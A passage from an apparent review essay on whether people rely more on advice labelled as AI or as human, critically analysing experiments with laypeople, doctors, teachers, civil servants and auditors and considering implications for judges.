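The third experiment is the most informative about uncritical acceptance because half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this wrong advice less weight than correct advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a harsher penalty for an algorithm's bad advice. But the extra drop of 0.035 is smaller than the 0.059 by which the algorithm label raised the weight of advice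 in this experiment, so participants seem to have given even wrong advice slightly more weight when it came from the algorithm.

It is also unclear how much of the drop reflects scrutiny. A number that is double the correct one is usually further from a participant's own guess than the correct number is, and people may discount it for that reason without looking at the photograph again.

One result suggests that the label affected effort. In the first experiment, participants who received the algorithm's advice spent less time on each photograph and were more confident in their own first guesses. The groups did not differ on the first photograph, before anyone had received advice. Perhaps people who expect help from an algorithm try less hard beforehand. But the difference in time was barely significant, and the extra confidence could also come from having seen good advice.

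Algorithms don't always have this advantage over other laypeople. Zheng and colleagues (2025), who also used numerical estimates, found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers. The type of task also matters. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, Riva and colleagues compared the influence of an AI with that of one other person. They expected the AI to have more influence when participants had to count something, and people did conform more to it on objective tasks.

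### What people believe about the adviser

If people follow algorithms because they think algorithms are better at counting, the preference should disappear or reverse on a task where they think people are better. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this with four tasks, in which participants identified the period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, and, from details such as age and education, whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The advice was the average answer of about 50 people who had done the task earlier, but in some cases the researchers shifted it at random. The advice was right between 73% and 81% of the time, depending on the task.

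All participants learned that their adviser was 80% accurate, and a small icon of a person or a computer marked the source of the advice. The researchers counted how often participants moved their answer on the sliding scale by more than a trivial amount.

| Task | Participants expected better answers from | Answer changed, human label | Answer changed, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
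| city in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| sarcasm | people | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The labels made a difference of about six percentage points on every task, in favour of the source that participants thought was better at it. For paintings, participants used the advice more often when it was labelled as AI. The advice was better than most participants' own answers, so accuracy rose more with the AI label (11.8 points) than with the human label (7.1 points).

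When participants did change their answers, they moved about as far whether the advice was labeled as human or AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use advice (activation) and then how much weight to give it (integration). The label affects activation but not integration.

An average weight of advice doesn't show whether more people used the advice or users moved further towards it. Suppose that everyone who uses the advice on paintings moves halfway towards it. The average weight is then 0.523 × 0.5 = 0.26 with the AI label and 0.460 × 0.5 = 0.23 with the human label. The average is about 14% higher with the AI label, although users moved equally far under both labels. The differences that Bogert and colleagues found could have arisen in the same way.

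If the label mainly affects whether people consider the advice at all, those who distrust the source will ignore its advice without weighing it, while those who trust the source will treat its advice much as they would anyone's. A warning that AI makes mistakes might then lead people to ignore more of its advice without helping them judge the rest.

The evidence for the second half of this account is weaker than for the first, because it comes from comparing only people who changed their answers, and the label helped determine who those people were. If the AI label leads some hesitant people to use the advice, but they change their answers only slightly, they lower the average change in the AI group and could hide a real effect on everyone else.

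The role of beliefs is also less settled than it appears from the table. In another experiment with paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the adviser was 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%, but kept the advice the same. Participants' beliefs about AI and people predicted their use of advice when the stated accuracy was 80%, but had almost no effect at 65%, and the relationship reversed at 95%. The result at 80% shows that prior beliefs can still affect the use of advice when both advisers have the same stated accuracy, but how beliefs and stated accuracy combine is still unclear.

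The same team recruited 37 practising dermatologists to decide whether to biopsy a skin lesion after seeing one photograph of it. The advice came from an AI model and was right 83.3% of the time. The dermatologists changed their answers in 29.8% of cases with the human label and 29.7% with the AI label, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% with both. More experienced dermatologists used the advice less often under either label.

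The label made no apparent difference here, but a sample of 37 people is too small to rule out one as large as the six points found among laypeople. Vodrahalli and colleagues also note that doctors normally get human advice from a colleague they trust, whereas the human adviser in this study was a stranger. A dermatologist has little reason to prefer a stranger to a program with the same accuracy.

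### ChatGPT, students and linguists

A cleaner test of whether it matters which human the AI is compared with would keep the task the same and change only the human adviser. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) came close to this at the University of Osaka. In the main experiment, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles, some written entirely by humans, some entirely by GPT-2 (an early language model), and some started by humans and continued by GPT-2. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, received an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student in the session, and then answered again.

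The students relied more on ChatGPT than on each other. The advice differed as well as the label, because each adviser's estimates were real. Average accuracy was almost equal, at 72.1% for ChatGPT and 71.9% for the students, where 100% means a perfect estimate, but the spread of the estimates could still have differed. If ChatGPT's errors were less erratic than a random student's, for example, participants may have responded to that rather than to the label.

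Neither adviser was especially accurate. A score of 72% means an average error of 28 percentage points, and answering "50%" for every article would have scored 60.3%. The students scored 70.8% before they saw any advice, nearly as high as ChatGPT. Those advised by ChatGPT still improved, from 70.3% to 73.4%, while those advised by other students improved from 71.3% to 72.7%. Two equally accurate people can often improve by moving their estimates towards each other, because their errors partly cancel out.

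Fu and Hanaki then ran another experiment in which some of the advice came from linguists, who might be expected to recognise machine-written text. Participants relied more on the linguists than on other students or ChatGPT. Reliance on ChatGPT had fallen since the main experiment, where it was higher than reliance on the linguists in the new one. Fu and Hanaki suggest that people's beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed over time.

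If they are right, people's preference between an AI and an expert can reverse even when the task and the expert stay the same. Results from 2019 or 2021, when the typical label was "algorithm", may then poorly predict how people treat chatbots now. The comparison between experts and students is more reliable and suggests studies with peers as the human advisers understate how much people rely on human experts.

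Fu and Hanaki also applied the two-step analysis of activation and integration to their data. Both the source of the advice and participants' beliefs about it affected both steps. This contradicts the finding that the label stops mattering once people have decided to use the advice, but the advice also differed in content, which could explain some of the effect on integration.

### Doctors, financial experts and sports experts

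Medical and financial decisions are closer to those in which people normally defer to experts. In *Paging Dr. JARVIS!*, Larkin and colleagues (2021) gave Americans a hypothetical medical or financial risk. Participants decided whether to act immediately or wait for more information, and rated their confidence. They then learned that either a human expert or an AI had analysed their case and recommended acting or waiting, and they decided again. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* is based on this study.

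Participants moved further towards the human expert's recommendation than towards the AI's, although the size of the difference depended on whether the risk was medical or financial. Bogert and colleagues found the opposite with crowds. The scenarios had no known right answer and either recommendation could have been sensible, so the result doesn't necessarily show that people over-trust experts.

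Verdickt and Stradi ran a larger study with 3,600 US participants. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), participants also preferred human analysts' forecasts of the S&P 500 share index to those from AI. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts than others did.

*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar result for health advice, at least for credibility. In its experiment, 1,502 US adults judged advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. They found the human nurse more credible, but whether the advice seemed intuitive often mattered more than who gave it. This is some evidence of limited scrutiny, since people compared the advice with what they already believed. That comparison helps when the adviser is wrong but hurts when correct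 medical advice is surprising, as the answer to the Monty Hall problem is.

The human expert had no such advantage in a study of the 2024 Olympic Games. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate the chance that a team would win its match in football, handball or field hockey. They recruited mainly through sports clubs, and participants rated their own expertise at a median of 7 out of 10. For each match, a participant saw either no advice or a probability attributed to an expert or an AI. The researchers had made up these probabilities by shifting a realistic estimate slightly up or down.

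Comparing participants who saw high and low versions of the advice gives a measure similar to weight of advice, which can't be calculated in the usual way because participants gave only one estimate per match. The two versions differed by about 15 percentage points, and participants who saw the high version gave estimates 4.75 points higher on average than those who saw the low one. Their estimates therefore moved by about 32% of the difference in the advice (4.75/15). The figure was about 36% for the AI label and 27% for the expert label.

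The 1.32-point difference between labels was not statistically significant (p = .156). Its standard error of 0.93 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 points in the expert's favour to 3.1 points in the AI's. At the upper end, the AI would have had nearly twice as much influence as the expert, so the study can't establish that the two were equal. It is evidence against a large preference for the expert.

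Participants' accounts of the advice did not match how they used it. Asked which advice had helped most, 29% chose the expert's, 17% the AI's and 51% neither. Yet even those who said neither had helped gave estimates 2.7 points higher after high advice than after low advice. A judge or doctor who honestly reports ignoring a score may likewise have shifted towards it without noticing.

Participants were also more confident in their estimates after seeing the AI's number than after seeing the expert's, by about 0.1 on a six-point scale. The difference was highly significant overall but came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29. In football it was 0.02, and in handball confidence was slightly higher after the expert's number. A general effect of the AI label should have appeared in all three sports. Wunderlich and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe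 the subgroup comparisons as exploratory, so the effect on confidence should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In another experiment, however, confidence fell. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on 440 people who received advice, presented as coming from AI, that disagreed with their own judgement. Those who rejected the advice lost more confidence than the others. The two findings can be partly reconciled, because the Olympic participants had not committed themselves to an answer before they saw the AI's number, so it could support their estimate. AI advice that contradicts a decision someone has already made is more likely to unsettle them, especially if they reject the advice.

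The Olympic result also depends on the kind of expert people have in mind. Wunderlich and colleagues cite research in which sports experts predicted results no better than laypeople and worse than a simple rule based on world rankings. A sports fan who has heard many confident pundits make wrong predictions may have low expectations of them. Klingbeil and colleagues' game experiment, in which the expert label had no significant effect, has the same weakness.

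In workplaces, people may also defer to someone because of their position. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments in which participants judged an employee who refused to help a notoriously selfish colleague. Most rated the refusal close to neutral. They then saw a manager's verdict, and whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference. When participants saw two opposing verdicts together, they preferred the AI's only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. The researchers suggest that approval from a human manager may look like an endorsement of revenge, while approval from an AI looks more like the application of a rule. This is a guess, because they did not measure what participants thought of the managers' motives, but a general preference for either source would have produced a different pattern.

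### Written answers and conversations

The advice in all of these experiments was short, such as a number or a verdict. Chatbots and doctors usually also give reasons, and their wording can influence people more than the label does.

For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used 150 medical questions with answers from doctors and from an AI, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*. Physicians had rated the AI's answers for accuracy. Laypeople could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they found even the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors'. Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

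So the participants trusted bad medical advice because of its text, not because they knew it came from an AI. They trusted AI-written text at least as much as doctors' text. This result is easy to confuse with the effect of labels. When the researchers added labels, participants trusted accurate AI answers more if they believed that a doctor had written them.

PsyPost adds that the results might have been different if the doctors had clearly been trying to give their best answers. A doctor's brief reply to a stranger online compares poorly with several polished paragraphs from a program. The study measured what people said they would do, and someone who says they would follow advice from a web page may still call their own doctor first.

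Length and style probably also explain why GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in an experiment at the University of British Columbia (UBC). In *Should I go vegan*, Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues (2025) had participants pretend to be considering a change, such as going vegan, buying an electric car or going to graduate school, and discuss it in a text chat with a human persuader or GPT-4. The 33 participants found GPT-4 more persuasive on every topic, according to UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025).

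GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as a human. It also gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands, and agreed with participants more often. The researchers had told it not to reveal that it was a computer, but almost all participants worked this out. Knowing this evidently didn't stop them from finding it persuasive. But the experiment can't measure the effect of the label, because the human and the AI wrote such different messages. The participants were also playing a role, and there is no wrong answer to whether someone should go vegan.

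In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of participants who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers paid to persuade also moved participants towards the fund they promoted, but by significantly less.

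The 30-point fall is relative to participants who received no advice, so it estimates the harm that the bad advice did. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Signs of interest are one of Goldman's five grounds for doubting an expert, but participants seem to have ignored them here. In a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release, Guhling concludes that AI advice influences decisions more than human advice does, whether the advice is good or bad.

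Greubel and colleagues' human advisers wrote their own messages, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust an AI more because it is an AI. It may show that a language model writes better sales pitches. The combined effect of label and content is the right measure of whether customers are safe with a bank's chatbot, but not of whether people are less critical of advice because it comes from a machine.

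### How far the comparator explains the results

The table leaves out the studies in which the human and the AI wrote freely. It includes Fu and Hanaki's study because the advisers' estimates were about equally accurate.

| Study | Task | Human comparator | Was the advice ever wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogert and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | counting people in photographs | crowd of 5,000 | no | more weight on the algorithm, mainly for hard photographs in experiment 2 |
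| Bogert and colleagues, experiment 3 | counting people in photographs | crowd of 5,000 | yes, half was double the true number | more weight on the algorithm, but a larger drop when it was wrong |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, laypeople | paintings, cities, incomes, sarcasm | peers | yes, about a fifth to a quarter | AI used more on three tasks, less on sarcasm |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, dermatologists | whether to biopsy | unknown person | yes, about a sixth | no difference |
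| Fu and Hanaki, main experiment | human-written share of news articles | fellow students | yes, off by 28 points on average | more reliance on ChatGPT |
| Fu and Hanaki, later experiment | human-written share of news articles | linguists | yes | mixed |
| Larkin and colleagues | acting on medical and financial risks | human expert | no known right answer | more movement towards the expert |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | chances of winning Olympic matches | sports expert | yes, slightly too high or too low | no significant difference |

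Laypeople favored the algorithm more when it was compared with peers or crowds than with experts. The type of task could explain this difference, because researchers have mostly used crowds for counting and experts for medicine or money. Reliance on the linguists in Osaka is the best evidence that the choice of human adviser matters, because there the students and the linguists advised on the same kind of articles.

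People's beliefs about accuracy can explain most of the results in the table without any special attitude to machines. People plausibly think that a program counts better than a crowd, that a crowd recognises sarcasm better than a program, and that a doctor knows more about health than either. In the checking model, the label changes a person's estimate of p, the chance that the advice is right. Giving more weight to the adviser with the higher p is sensible if the estimate is correct. A source-label experiment therefore measures bias only to the extent that the experimenter has equalised p. Participants who were told that both advisers were 80% accurate still behaved as if the advisers differed.

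Only experiments that include some wrong advice can measure over-reliance. Bogert and colleagues' third experiment comes closest to comparing over-reliance on the two sources, and the label had a small effect there. If a participant first guesses 100 people and the advice is 200, a difference of 0.059 in the weight given to the advice changes the final answer by about six people. The advice itself has a much larger influence, since a participant who gives it a weight of 0.4 moves 40 people from the first guess under either label.

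Low stakes may make people more willing to accept advice, or less concerned about who gave it. Participants in the Olympic experiment had nothing to gain from a good prediction, and Wunderlich and colleagues think this may have weakened the effect of the label. Fu and Hanaki's students could earn up to 2,300 yen on top of a fixed fee, but they could not lose money. In a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people strongly favoured human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but this preference faded when they evaluated the advice as bystanders. If higher stakes have a similar effect to personal involvement, a patient facing an operation would favour the human doctor more than an online participant does.

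The samples also make it risky to generalise. Just over half of the Osaka students were engineers and 77% were men. The Olympic sample was 72% male, and the men in it were more likely than the women to call the AI the most helpful source. However, Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting and sarcasm tasks with about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia and found broadly similar results, though the link between beliefs and the use of advice was not statistically clear in Asia.

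Source-label experiments also remove much of what distinguishes human and machine advisers in practice, because both advisers deliver the same answer at the same speed. Outside such experiments, a chatbot answers a medical question within seconds, while a careful doctor may pause, ask for another test or admit to being unsure. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes experiments by Colombatto and Fleming in which participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and judged how confident each one was. They took a quick response as a sign of confidence.

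## The same comparison among doctors, officials and teachers

Laypeople in label experiments usually have little training in the task, so a preference for one adviser may reflect only their guesses about which adviser is better at it. Professionals can check more of the advice themselves and know from experience how good their colleagues are. Fewer experiments have given doctors, teachers and officials the same advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

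### Eight chest X-rays

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large experiments of this kind with doctors and is still among the most informative. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the US and Canada. Internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant reviewed eight patient cases, each with an X-ray, a short medical history, and suggested findings and a diagnosis. The suggestions were right for six cases and wrong for two, which were chosen at random for each participant.

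Human experts had prepared all the advice. Some physicians read that it came from CHEST-AI, a "well-trained" AI model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, "an experienced radiologist". Both advisers were described as having a performance record on par with experts in the field. The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison because the advice and the stated accuracy were the same, the human adviser was an expert, and some of the advice was wrong.

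Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings differed by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. But the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate.

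Gaube and colleagues also report how many physicians were wrong on both cases with wrong advice, and how many were right on both. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often each group accepted a wrong diagnosis.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| accepted one of the two | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
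| share of all wrong diagnoses accepted | 50% | 62% |

Two cases are too few to show that some doctors are more gullible than others, although Gaube and colleagues call the physicians in the first row "susceptible". If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both by luck. For the other physicians, with a 62% chance each time, the figure would be about 38%. The observed shares are only slightly higher. This may be why none of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as experience and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

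The radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the right ones. The other physicians rejected 38% of the wrong ones and about 25% of the right ones. In the checking model, with free checking, it pays to examine the advice if the adviser's accuracy is below d/(d + f):

radiologists: 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 83%

other physicians: 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.25) ≈ 60%

The advice was right 75% of the time. Radiologists were right in about 80% of cases, so they did better than they would have by accepting all of it. The other physicians were right in about 66%, and would have scored about nine percentage points higher if they had accepted every diagnosis. They accepted too much wrong advice and rejected too much right advice. The second mistake lowered their accuracy more because there was three times as much right advice as wrong.

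These figures slightly overstate the physicians' accuracy, because anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, even if the alternative they typed in was also wrong.

### What the missing unaided group changes

Every physician in the experiment received advice, so the results don't show how they would have done alone. Some of the cases involved disease that is known to be easy to miss on an X-ray, such as disease behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis in such a case might well have missed the disease without any advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 40% of doctors who never saw the program's wrong suggestion made the same error. The 50% and 62% in the table are therefore upper limits on how often the advice misled Gaube's physicians, and the true rates could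 be much lower.

This problem does not invalidate the comparison between labels. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the two groups should have had about the same unaided error rate, and any difference in their answers would come from the label.

A more serious weakness is that the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference. In both groups, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.4 times as high with the human label as with the AI label (p = .18 for the radiologists and .08 for the others). If the variables are coded in the usual way, these estimates apply to the cases with wrong advice, where a correct diagnosis meant rejecting the advice.

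If a physician in the second group would reject half of the wrong diagnoses from CHEST-AI, this estimate implies that the same physician would reject about 58% of those from Dr. Johnson (95% confidence interval 49% to 66%). This is good evidence against these doctors deferring much more to a named radiologist than to a program. It is weaker evidence against their deferring much more to the program, and a follow-up with more wrong cases per doctor would be useful.

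The setting probably encouraged acceptance under both labels. The physicians saw the diagnosis before forming their own view, and agreeing took one click while disagreeing meant typing an alternative. The invitation listed the study's total length as 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per patient. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors normally ask for a colleague's opinion after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software may display its answer first, in which case doctors in a real hospital could over-rely on it more than on colleagues, even though the label itself makes no difference.

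### What doctors think of AI advice and what they do with it

The radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower than advice labelled as human but followed it about as often. Gaube and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the difference in ratings was too small to affect a diagnosis and that radiologists gave the ratings they thought were expected of them. Whatever the reason, a doctor's stated opinion of a program is a poor guide to whether the doctor will catch its mistakes.

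*Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* reports a follow-up to the study of medical answers by Shekar and colleagues. Doctors judged the AI's answers significantly less accurate than human doctors' answers when they knew which were which, but saw no significant difference when they didn't know. The label affected the doctors' opinions, but the test only asked them to evaluate answers, and radiologists with a similar prejudice went on to accept the AI's wrong diagnoses.

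Other label experiments also found, as Gaube and colleagues did, that the label made little difference to behaviour. The 37 dermatologists in Vodrahalli's study changed their answers equally often under both labels. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty received consultation advice, the kind a hospital doctor requests from a specialist in another field. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them, and rated both equally highly.

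The equal ratings differ less from the earlier result than they seem to. In Gaube's study, the internists and emergency physicians didn't rate the AI significantly lower either. Only the radiologists did, and they were judging a program that appeared to do their own job. Doctors may be more critical of AI in their own specialty than in others, perhaps because they see more of its faults or feel more threatened by it.

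Equal adoption also doesn't mean that the faculty were uncritical, because the recommendations may have been sound.

Evidence conflicts on how well doctors resist an AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, and this resilience increased with clinical experience. In the trial in Pakistan, by contrast, doctors trained to use AI did clearly worse with flawed recommendations than with correct ones.

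The studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differed. A doctor who can easily make the diagnosis alone is neither helped nor harmed by the AI's advice. Among Gaube's radiologists, too, more experience went with higher accuracy, though they still failed to catch half of the wrong diagnoses. Neither the Columbia study nor the trial in Pakistan can show whether doctors would have resisted bad advice from a human colleague any better.

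### A wrong mark for a Greek student

Teachers offer a useful test because researchers can make the right answer obvious. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a preregistered study, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

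The mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the work deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the right mark in seconds. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

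| Version | Right mark | Average remaining error, human label | Average remaining error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues' headline figure is a 22% increase, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the 1.38 points that remained when teachers thought a human had made the error. The adjustment accounts for differences in the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, which is also a reasonable estimate.

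Even 0.30 points is small next to the error that teachers left under either label. The harsh 5 was three points too low. On average, teachers left 46% of that error when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 53% when it was labelled as an AI's, even though the evidence against it was on the page.

Not all of that was deference, since some teachers would presumably have given the work a 7 anyway because they considered the one wrong answer serious. No group marked the same work without a suggested grade, so their number is unknown. Some participants may also have read quickly, because the incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

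Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on the direction of its errors. The table seems to support this at first glance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the harsh result.

The lenient estimate is so imprecise that its interval also includes a difference of 0.30. Based on the two estimates in the table, the effect of the label differs between the versions by 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could explain the difference. However, Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyse both versions in one model.

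The teachers corrected generous marks less well than harsh ones, leaving more error in the lenient version under both labels. Many teachers may simply dislike giving a student 2 out of 10.

### Why the teachers may have deferred to a harsh AI

After entering their mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a particular belief. The calculation multiplies two quantities:

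indirect effect = (change in the belief due to the label) × (change in the error due to the belief)

In the harsh version, the indirect effect was 0.218 points through perceived ability (73% of the total effect of 0.30) and 0.143 points through perceived responsibility (48%). The two shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each belief separately and the beliefs overlap. The researchers think teachers left the AI's harsh mark alone because they thought the AI was more competent.

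This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their results. In both versions, teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first quantity in the formula is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. Teachers would then have left less error when they thought the grader was more able, which is the opposite of the proposed mechanism.

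The order of the questions is another problem, as Goulas and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to call the grader competent, so the decision may have shaped the belief. The analysis doesn't establish why the label mattered, but it suggests what a later experiment could test, for example by giving some teachers the grader's track record.

The effect of the label in the harsh version was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, even though the last group might have been expected to supervise an AI better. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of their counterparts, so the differences are uncertain. The teachers as a whole were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students, averaging −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Like Gaube's radiologists,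 they accepted AI's mistakes despite their reservations about it.

### Civil servants, police officers and auditors

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in 2023 on advice in public administration. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers looked for automation bias by testing whether people followed the algorithm more than the expert. They didn't find it among ordinary citizens in the first two experiments or among 1,345 civil servants in the third.

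They also tested for what they call selective adherence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a later study of hiring, describes this as the tendency to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches one's existing stereotypes or beliefs. People generally need less evidence to keep a belief than to give it up. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

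The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on an algorithm wrongly accused many families of fraud, with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in participants as well as timing, so officials might have been less selective even without the scandal.

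Selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits a prejudice, complicates the idea of uncritical acceptance. People who do this don't defer to the adviser in general, and may look independent in an experiment that counts how often they reject advice. But they still fail to examine the evidence when the advice and their prejudice are wrong in the same way. A human reviewer would therefore do little to correct a biased program if they shared its bias.

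*‘Just like I thought’* tested a realistic mock system for predicting crime with Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on trust. This suggests that officers would not defer blindly to the system, but also that it would be unlikely to correct their mistakes. The experiment varied the recommendation and the explanation, so it doesn't show whether officers would treat a human analyst differently.

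Military training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the US Military Academy was less susceptible to it than the general public. The paper also concludes that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. A course that teaches officers to distrust faulty systems could therefore leave them as likely as before to ignore good advice from a reliable one.

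Auditors are the clearest case of professionals who discount evidence from a machine. In a 2022 experiment by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues, auditors received evidence that contradicted a complex estimate in a client's accounts. They proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An auditor has to defend a large correction to the client, and that may be easier with a specialist's opinion than with a program's output. If so, the auditors may have trusted both sources equally but acted less on the AI system's evidence.

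Cybersecurity research has so far produced less evidence about professionals. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) found that participants disagreed more with recommendations labelled as coming from AI. But the participants were 57 master's students, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary and say it needs repeating with experienced analysts.

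### From these professions to judges

The label experiments with professionals don't point to a general preference for AI or for human experts. Auditors gave an AI's evidence less weight than a human expert's, teachers corrected less of a harsh error when it was attributed to an AI, and doctors and civil servants showed no significant difference. These differences probably depend more on the task than on a fixed attitude to AI.

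The label also has a modest effect compared with how much wrong advice people accept from anyone. Radiologists in Gaube's experiment accepted half of the wrong diagnoses, and Greek teachers left nearly half of a colleague's obvious error uncorrected. A hospital that replaced a program with a senior radiologist, or the reverse, would still have to worry about doctors accepting mistakes. How often they did so would depend mainly on the adviser's error rate and how easily the doctors could spot the errors.

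This research includes almost no sitting judges. The closest parallel is with Gaube's less expert group, who accepted 62% of the wrong diagnoses, because judges reading a psychological report are working outside the field they trained in. Internists at least look at chest X-rays regularly, while many judges have never scored a psychological test. But judges are used to hearing experts contradict each other and have to give reasons in public, so they might be more careful than the comparison suggests.

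A label experiment with judges would be hard to score because no later event reveals whether a defendant was fit to stand trial. Researchers could instead plant a contradiction, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did. Each judge would read a competence report, attributed to either a psychologist or a program, whose conclusion conflicts with a test score a few pages earlier. The researchers would then count how many judges asked about the score before ruling.

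Without such an experiment, one can only ask whether effects of the size found in other professions could explain the court records. The examiner's opinion seems to have settled at least 90% of competence rulings in Alabama, while the risk score settled about a fifth of bail decisions in Wisconsin. Teachers left 7 to 10 percentage points more of the harsh error in place when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. If judges respond to labels at all like these professionals, most of the gap between examiners and risk scores must have a cause other than the examiner being human.

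## Surveys and mock-jury studies: what people say about relying on experts and AI

Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. A survey would capture only the ratings. These are still useful because people's opinions of an adviser affect whom they consult and whether patients, colleagues and courts see relying on AI as legitimate. But a survey can't measure over-reliance, because respondents don't have to make decisions after receiving wrong advice.

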